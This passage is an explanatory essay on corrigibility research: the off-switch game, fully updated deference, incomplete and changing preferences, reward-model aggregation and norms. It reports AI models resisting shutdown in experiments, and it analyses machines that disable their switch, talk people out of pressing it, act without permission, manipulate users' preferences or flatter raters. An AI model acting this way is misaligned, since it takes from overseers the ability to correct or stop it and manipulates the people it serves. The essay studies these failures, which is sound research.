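Hard-coding the machine to shut down when the button is pressed fails if a faulty machine can reach the risky outcome by a route that avoids the button, since its planning can account for what the button does. Carey considered rewarding the machine for accepting shutdown. If the reward is large, even a correct machine shuts down and does nothing useful. If the reward exactly matches the machine's expected loss from shutting down, trivial considerations determine whether it bypasses the button. It would bypass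 the button for a slight benefit, such as being able to reuse the button's parts, unless doing so also had a slight disadvantage that outweighed the benefit.

A defender of reward uncertainty can reply that the machine was uncertain about too little. Suppose it had allowed a 10% chance that its sign was wrong. Before hearing from the human, it would have valued the risky action at about 23. A shutdown order from someone who errs 1% of the time would have lowered this to about −38, so the machine would have shut down. This works for any error that the designers think to include. Carey answers that a shutdown button is meant for the errors they didn't think of. For example, a machine might record a good action and a bad one under the same name. It would pass Milli and colleagues' trial period with a perfect score, because it would seem to predict every order, and then carry out the bad action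 forever.

Carey thought it feasible to combine assistance games with a small, separately verified module that can override everything else. The module would have to work even if the prior and the reward function were wrong, and the machine would need a small incentive to keep the module. The theorem about deference doesn't provide that incentive when the machine's assumptions are faulty.

### Fully updated deference

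A machine defers because it has something to learn, so it may have no reason to defer once it has learned it. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute called this the problem of fully updated deference, and Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* sets out the argument.

Suppose Rob has studied Alice for years and has narrowed the value of a booking to between 5 and 15. Booking is worth 10 on average. If Alice judges perfectly, deferring to her is also worth 10, because she would approve every time. If she errs with probability *e*, deferring is worth 10 × (1 − e), so even a 1% error rate makes it better to book without asking.

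A machine that can foresee this may resist shutdown much earlier. In the earlier example, where Rob's belief ran from −40 to +60, deferring is worth 15.4 if Alice errs 10% of the time. Suppose Rob could instead disable its switch, learn exactly what the booking is worth by observing Alice, and then book only if it is good for her. That would be worth 18 if the learning were free and complete. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had acknowledged that the human's decision about the switch is the only source of information in their game, and that a machine with other sources might prefer to use those.

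If Rob's final belief is correct, Alice loses little except her say in the decision. The danger arises if the booking is really worth −20 and Rob's belief rules this out. Her refusal would then be the only warning, and Rob would attribute it to human error. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), Astral Codex Ten's account of this dispute between Yudkowsky's institute and Russell's centre at Berkeley, describes a hypothetical AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. Its uncertainty about their preferences is real but covers only the colour.

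More evidence may not correct a mistaken belief about the reward, because the machine may interpret all of it with the wrong assumptions about how people choose. Arbital considers making the machine believe that it can't learn more by observation, but this would remove its reason to defer. A machine defers only if it thinks that what people do depends on the true reward, and in that case it can learn by observing them. Uncertainty that the machine can never resolve doesn't help either, because the machine can act on the average of the possible rewards.

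The argument is therefore mainly about the machine's starting assumptions. Arbital grants that if designers knew how to specify assumptions that reliably led to the right values, they would have solved most of the problem and could let the machine act on what it learned. The argument defeats the hope that uncertainty would protect people from a machine with bad starting assumptions. This hope was probably the most attractive part of the proposal, since designers who could be sure of the assumptions would need an off switch much less.

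A machine can also have reason to defer when it is certain about a person's values. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a machine may know someone's utility function exactly and still lack a fact that the person has. A machine booking a hotel for Alice might know her taste perfectly but not know that she has cancelled her trip. It would then be uncertain about the value of the booking and would still benefit from asking her. This reason to defer weakens as machines come to know more than the people they ask.

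### Machines that would rather not ask

Neth (2025) argues in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* that the result can fail even without a bug or years of learning. Good's theorem covers only agents that maximise expected utility and are certain that they will update by Bayes' rule. Designers may want a machine that gives extra weight to bad outcomes, but such a machine can prefer to avoid information because it might be misleading. Exact Bayesian updating is also computationally intractable in general, so a realistic machine should allow that it might update wrongly.

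The second problem is that Rob may not be certain of learning what Alice really prefers. It might mishear her, or she might be lying or deceiving herself. Take the belief that ran from −10 to +90, where booking is worth 40. If her answer is misleading with probability *e*, then

value of deferring = 0.9 × (1 − e) × 45 − 0.1 × e × 5 = 40.5 − 41e

Rob stops deferring once *e* passes about 1.2%, compared with 31% in the first example. A more confident machine stops deferring at a lower rate of human error, yet people most need to correct a machine when it is confident and wrong.

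The example also shows that learning from Alice is different from deferring to her. At an error rate of 2%, Rob loses nothing by listening to Alice, as long as it remains free to ignore her. If she says no, her refusal is fairly likely to be a mistake, so Rob still expects the booking to be worth about 2.8 on average and books the hotel anyway.

One reply is that a sensible assistant with Rob's belief would do the same. Neth agrees, if the belief is reasonable. But the game was supposed to spare designers from getting the machine's objective right in advance, and now they have to get its prior right instead. Another reply is that failures to defer might be rare. Neth answers that misleading signals are common in ordinary life, and that a single failure could be irreversible. He borrows Russell's example of a machine so confident that it fixes the climate without asking, using a method that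 permanently turns the sky orange.

### When each side knows something the other doesn't

In the original game, the human knows everything relevant. Garber and colleagues studied what happens when both sides have private information. In their example, an assistant has some code that would delete files for Alice. She knows which version of the operating system she has, and the assistant knows which version the code is for. Each combination is equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0:

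| Alice's system | Code for version 1 | Code for version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, Alice should refuse on version 1, where the code is worth −1 on average, and approve on version 2, where it is worth 2. The average result is 1. If the assistant instead asks only about version 2 code, and runs version 1 code without asking because the worst result is a harmless failure, the average rises to (3 − 1 + 0 + 5) / 4 = 1.75. The best assistant therefore sometimes acts without asking Alice, even though she is perfectly rational and it has exactly the same goals.

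One remedy is for the assistant to tell Alice which code it has. She could then make every decision herself, for an average of 2. Garber and colleagues proved that an assistant can always defer if it can pass on everything it has observed, or if the human already knows everything it knows. When neither condition holds, more information can make the assistant defer less often. In a variant with three system versions, giving Alice the full version number instead of just its first digit raises the average result from 1 to 1.33, but the best assistant then asks less often. Letting the assistant send a few more messages can have the same effect on deference.

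None of this harms Alice as long as the assistant's model is right, but someone watching the assistant run code without permission could not easily tell whether it was helping her or had a faulty objective. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) extends the analysis to a machine that knows how good its own proposals are and a human who doesn't.

### Building deference in directly

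Other designs make deference a goal in its own right. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) gives a machine five separate objectives, with deference first and the task last, and weights them so that success at the task can never outweigh a failure to defer. Nayebi proves that in a one-step game with private information, the machine waits for the human however error-prone the human is. In the hotel example, Rob would ask Alice even if she answered at random, and would get 5 when booking would have given it 10. Nayebi also proves that a machine can accept correction and still do harm. People are sure to benefit overall only if they reliably stop harmful actions and shutting down is safe. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) modifies any goal so that the machine accepts updates to it, whereas the off-switch result assumes a machine that is already trying to serve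 people. *The Oversight Game* (2025) leaves preferences aside and examines when scarce human attention is worth using. Thornley suggests exploring agents with incomplete preferences, which have no preference between some outcomes.

Developers can also train or instruct a model to accept shutdown. Thornley doubts that training alone is enough, because an agent that has learned not to block a shutdown button might still talk people out of pressing it, or might block it when the stakes are higher than in training. The evidence on instructions is mixed. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) discusses an experiment in which Schlatter and colleagues told 13 models, partway through a list of maths problems, that continuing would trigger a shutdown. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88% to 95% of trials. An instruction to allow the shutdown cut this to 2% for o3 and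 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind then eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining how to comply. Thorstad infers that many of these failures came from unclear requests, and that they are weak evidence about what a model would do if its actions were catastrophic, though the experiments are equally weak evidence that it would comply.

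## When preferences are incomplete, changing or conflicting

Inverse reinforcement learning, assistance games and the off-switch game mostly describe a person by a single reward function that gives every outcome a number and never changes. Even when the machine is uncertain about that function, these approaches assume that one exists. But people sometimes can't rank two outcomes. They also change their minds, sometimes because of the machines they use, and they disagree with one another.

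### Options that a person can't rank

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of someone who can stay in a democracy, where she is at severe risk of poverty, or move to a country where she would have material security but no political freedom. Suppose she thinks about it for months and still can't say which is better. Two options are incomparable for a person if she neither prefers one to the other nor considers them equally good.

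A small bribe shows the difference between incomparable and equal. If staying and moving were exactly equal in value, an extra $100 for moving would settle the question, and it obviously wouldn't. No single number per option can express this. If neither option is better, they must have the same number, and then

value of moving with $100 > value of moving = value of staying

so she ought to prefer moving with $100 to staying, which she doesn't. Two numbers per option can express it:

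| Option | Security | Freedom |
|---|---|---|
| Stay | 2 | 8 |
| Move | 8 | 2 |
| Move with $100 | 8.1 | 2 |

Here, one option counts as better than another only if it is at least as good on both scores and better on one. Moving with $100 is therefore better than moving without it, but neither is comparable with staying.

A machine that gives each option a single number can go badly wrong when a person's preferences are incomplete. Suppose she is asked on many different days whether she would rather emigrate or stay, and she picks each half the time. The machine will infer that the two are equally good for her, so it will recommend emigrating if she is offered $100 to do so. More answers of the same kind would increase its confidence in that inference.

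Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, model a forced choice between incomparable options by supposing that the person adds up her scores using weights that vary from one occasion to the next. If the weight on security averages 0.55, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and she chooses to move whenever it is above 0.5, she will choose to move 69% of the time. A machine using the noisy choice rule with β at 1 would infer that moving is worth 0.8 more to her than staying, and would wrongly count the other 31% of her answers as mistakes.

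This matters for the off switch, because a machine that is certain of a person's utility and treats her as prone to error has no reason to defer to her. Benavoli and colleagues simulated 1,000 games with noisy choices, and a machine that kept only its single best estimate of the utility never deferred. Forcing a rational person to choose can therefore lead a machine to stop deferring to her.

Benavoli and colleagues propose letting people answer that they can't compare two options, which the usual way of collecting preferences for language models doesn't allow. The machine then learns several utility functions for one person. In a small demonstration, a program recovered the shape of two hidden functions from 100 choices of this kind. With several functions, deferring to a rational person is never worse on every function than acting alone. This guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because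 if the machine's proposal and the status quo are incomparable, acting immediately isn't worse on every function either. Much of the protection comes from the assumption that the machine does nothing in such cases.

### Leaving gaps in the machine's own preferences

Incomplete preferences might also make a machine easier to control. An assistant that adds up its reward over all its tasks has a reason to steer its user towards easy requests, and to avoid being shut down, which would end its reward. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, building on Thornley's work, suggest sorting possible futures by which instructions arrive and when. The machine ranks futures with the same schedule of instructions, but has no preference between futures with different schedules. It then tries to do each task well, with no preference about which task comes next or whether one comes at all. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge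 that nobody yet knows how to build this into a system at scale.

An old objection to incomplete preferences is that an agent who has them can be cheated. Suppose the agent holds a ticket that lets it move and gives it $100. It has no preference between that and staying, so it agrees to swap the ticket for one to stay. It also has no preference between staying and moving without the money, so it swaps again and ends up moving without the $100. Some philosophers conclude that a rational agent must be able to rank all its options. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that the agent only needs a rule against accepting anything worse than an option it has already turned down, which would make it refuse the second swap.

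Benavoli and colleagues propose another way to make a machine accept shutdown. They start with a machine that gets a bonus for obeying a shutdown instruction, on top of its reward for tasks. If the bonus is 100 and each remaining task is worth 10, the machine obeys when it has nine tasks left and resists when it has eleven. An infinite bonus would outweigh any number of tasks, but every obedient plan would then be worth infinity, so the machine couldn't rank them. They therefore give each plan separate scores for obedience and task performance. The machine compares obedience first and uses task performance only to break ties, just as a dictionary orders words by their second letter only when their first letters match.

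That works when the instruction is fixed. If the machine can influence what people tell it, obeying "carry on" and obeying "shut down" tie on the first score. The tasks it could complete by carrying on would then break the tie, giving it a reason to talk people out of shutting it down. Benavoli and colleagues leave time out of their model and note that a machine might accept a worse outcome now to manipulate the button later. Strict priority suits few other rules. A machine that put "do not kill" above everything else could never drive a car, because every journey carries some risk of killing someone.

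### Whether there is a reward function to find

Spizzirri (2026) argues in *The Specification Trap* that assistance games can represent uncertainty about which utility function a person has, but not the possibility that she has none. The machine's probabilities for the candidate functions add up to one before it observes anything, so "none of these" starts with a probability of zero, which Bayes' rule can never raise. If no candidate is right, the machine usually becomes confident in whichever is least wrong.

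The argument that there is no such function rests on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's view that values such as liberty, equality and mercy have no common measure. If Berlin was right, better inference won't find the correct weights, because there aren't any. People trade liberty against security all the time, but their choices don't show that they ranked the two, any more than the choice to stay or move will show that the woman in the example ranked those options.

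Spizzirri doesn't think that keeping several scores solves the problem, because the machine still has to choose one action. To do so, it must weight the scores, pick arbitrarily, or ask a person every time, which would take far too much of people's attention. Spizzirri is right that the scores can't settle the choice, but the machine can still use them to identify which decisions to hand over. Someone who wants to decide for herself whether to emigrate may be happy to let an assistant choose between two trains. The proposal's practicality depends on how many decisions people want to make themselves, which experiments would have to determine.

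Spizzirri adds that any fixed description of values goes out of date, partly because AI changes the world that the description covers. For example, a designer might define consent as a user's explicit approval. An assistant that has spent years winning the user's trust may get approval for things the user would once have refused. Spizzirri recommends systems whose values keep developing through interaction with people, although such systems would also change the people they learn from. Spizzirri leaves open whether anyone can build them.

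### Whose preferences count when the machine can change them

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), Carroll, Foote and colleagues imagine that Alice asks her assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. It isn't obvious which request the assistant should follow. If its developers trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, it may also have learned that soothing her worries about her health works better than nagging her. She would then end up content in a way that would have horrified her when she made the first request.

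In an assistance game, the numbers θ that fix a person's reward stay the same throughout. Carroll and colleagues let θ change, and let the machine's actions affect how it changes. One event can then get different scores from different versions of the same person. In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. The first time, Bob hates it and scores it −100. It turns him into a believer, and from then on he scores each further helping at 100. If showing him nothing is worth 0, the totals over three steps are:

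| Whose scores count | Show conspiracy theories | Show none | Machine's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob as he was at the start | −300 | 0 | None |
| Bob as he is at each step | 100 | 0 | Conspiracy theories |
| Bob as he is at the end | 300 | 0 | Conspiracy theories |

Recommender systems that add up clicks over time resemble the middle row, because each click comes from the user as they are at that moment. Carroll and colleagues liken standard RLHF to the last row, because raters judge an answer after it has affected them. This may help explain flattery, which improves the rater's opinion without improving the answer. Carroll and colleagues call both comparisons approximate.

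Using only Bob's original preferences, which looks safest in the table, also has problems. If Bob had started as a believer, the machine would keep him one, and would win him back if he began to have doubts. This approach can also push people away from who they were. In an example Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek wants above all to be a poet, even though it wouldn't make him happy. A machine that serves this ambition encourages him until he becomes a poet. He then hates the life, but the machine would go on encouraging him because it counts only the preferences he had before he tried it.

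Making the machine plan less far ahead doesn't reliably help either. A system that looks only one step ahead would leave Bob alone, because its first move loses 100 and brings no return within that step. But it would also choose clickbait, which pleases users now and loses their trust later. A system that plans further ahead would take that loss of trust into account, but it would also find it worthwhile to convert Bob.

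Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives, and each either permitted influence that people would probably object to or was too cautious to be much use. One objective uses the preferences people would have developed without the machine, but it still leads Derek into poetry. Another forbids the machine to alter how preferences develop, which often leaves it with nothing to do. The most cautious objective allows a policy only if every version of the person that the machine could bring about considers it at least as good as the machine doing nothing, and in Bob's case the only such policy is to do nothing.

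These small examples show only that each objective can fail, not how often it would. But the machine in them has perfect information about what every version of Bob wants and how he would change, so better inference wouldn't solve the problem. Carroll and colleagues point out that the mathematics may not settle it either. The numbers in Bob's table would also fit a child who hates her first piano lesson and is grateful for every later one, and many people would want her teacher to persist. The two cases differ in how the change comes about and whether it is good for the person, and reward functions that score only the machine's actions and their results leave out much of that. Carroll and colleagues suggest letting people also score the change from one set of preferences to another.

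Sometimes a person has no preference until a conversation produces one. Someone who asks for help planning a holiday may know only that she wants a rest. *Open-Universe Assistance Games* (2025) drops the fixed list of possible goals that an assistance game normally starts with. Instead, the machine uses a language model to write candidate goals in plain words during the conversation and keeps updating their probabilities, so it can infer a goal that no designer listed. But it still treats the goal as something to infer, even though its own suggestions may be creating it. If it mentions the northern lights before she has thought of anywhere to go, that suggestion is partly the cause of her later enthusiasm.

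### Pooled feedback as a vote

Developers usually train one reward model on judgements from many people, who may want different things. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved that, given unlimited comparisons in which every pair of options comes up equally often, such a model ranks options by their Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others on average. This rule follows from fitting the Bradley–Terry formula to everyone's answers at once, even though the developers never chose it.

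Suppose an assistant for school leavers has room for one item of advice. Sixty per cent of users prefer essay tips to scholarships and scholarships to student clubs. The other 40% prefer scholarships to clubs and clubs to essay tips. The comparisons come out like this:

| Advice | Beats essay tips | Beats scholarships | Beats clubs | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essay tips | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
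| Scholarships | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Clubs | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The reward model ranks scholarships first, although most users prefer essay tips to either alternative. If the developers had left out clubs, which nobody ranks first, essay tips would have won by 60 to 40. The majority could also make essay tips win by falsely claiming to prefer clubs to scholarships, which would change the averages to 60% for essay tips, 50% for clubs and 40% for scholarships.

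Scholarships may well be the better compromise here, since nobody ranks them last. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that Borda count gives the same ranking as average utility when people's disagreements follow the same pattern for every option. It does worse when a few people care a great deal. Their example is the Pell Grant, which helps low-income Americans pay for college. Suppose that 80% of an assistant's users are well off and find information about the grant a nuisance, with a utility of −1, while the other 20% get a utility of 50 from it. Including the information has an average utility of 9.2, but 80% of comparisons go against it, so the reward model learns to score answers that leave it out more highly.

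More comparisons wouldn't help, because each one records which option a person prefers but not by how much. The noisy choice rule makes this worse by treating an 80–20 split as a mild preference that everyone shares. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from anonymous comparisons like these.

They propose training the reward model to predict a range of scores for each answer, so that developers can tell from a wide range that people disagree. They tested this on a dataset in which half the comparisons asked which answer was more helpful and half asked which was less harmful. An ordinary reward model trained on both halves preferred the harmful answer for 25% of a set of prompts written to trick chatbots into giving one. A model that predicted a range and judged each answer by the bottom of it preferred the harmful answer for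 13%. It was 66% accurate at judging helpfulness, against 68% for the ordinary model. The improvement came from using the bottom of the range, since the same model preferred the harmful answer for 32% of the prompts when it used the average. However, the cautious model would also leave out the Pell Grant information. If leaving it out counts as 0 for everyone, that beats the lowest score for including it, which is −1.

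### Norms in place of preferences

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that an AI system should instead meet standards that suit its social role, and that the people with a stake in that role should negotiate and agree on those standards. For a general-purpose assistant, the standard is the ideal of a good assistant, which isn't the same as whatever its user wants. There would be many systems with different standards, rather than one system that adds up the preferences of humanity.

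They argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, and that a ranking records only the resulting preference. A rater who prefers a blunt answer to a flattering one may care about honesty or may just like short answers, and these two explanations imply different choices in the next case. Expected utility theory also provides no way to judge whether a preference is acceptable. And much of what developers record as preference is something else. For example, a rater who judges which of two answers is less harmful is applying a standard, and may personally prefer the other answer.

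Norms could help with several of the cases above. A rule that recommender systems must not change people's beliefs by deceiving them would protect Bob without anyone having to decide which version of his preferences should count. A college adviser has a duty to tell students about money they can claim, even when most students are rich. Both rules concern how the system behaves as well as how satisfied people end up.

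But someone has to apply norms to each case, and norms conflict. Spizzirri makes this objection to Constitutional AI, a method in which a model learns to criticise and revise its own answers according to written principles. An instruction to be helpful and harmless doesn't settle what to do when the two conflict, so training settles it in the model's parameters, where it is hard to inspect. Developers would also need to score how well a system follows its norms, and that score would be a proxy like any other. Negotiated agreements may be reached without the people who have most at stake.

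### What would decide between them

Preference models can be defended as idealisations that were never meant to be literally true. Economists find them very useful, and a reward function summarises a huge number of comparisons in a form that a machine can apply to new situations. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues largely accept this defence for limited tasks. They write that people are usually willing to trade their values off against each other within one task, so a single function can describe what they want. For example, a reward function can fully capture the goal of someone building a house in Minecraft from a blueprint. But they object to extending the idealisation to an assistant that advises on everything, for years.

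Part of this dispute could be tested experimentally. Researchers could let people say that they can't compare two options, improve one of them slightly and ask again. If people then nearly always chose the improved option, the original two were close to equal and a single score could represent their preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite experiments in which people have incomplete preferences, but AI designers also need to know how common these are in the decisions people would hand to a machine. Researchers could also train one assistant on a single reward function and another on several scores or on the norms of its role, using the same amount of human effort for each. The better assistant would be the one whose behaviour in unfamiliar situations people endorsed more often, both at the time and a year later.

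Negotiating norms has a real advantage if people agree much more about what a good adviser should do than about what they want. If they disagree about both, negotiation only moves the conflict from preferences to norms. This needs to be tested, but *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* sets out a research programme and doesn't report such a comparison.

No experiment can settle whether Derek's ambition should outweigh his later misery. The designer of a machine that could make him a poet has to make that judgement, and using a reward function only hides it.
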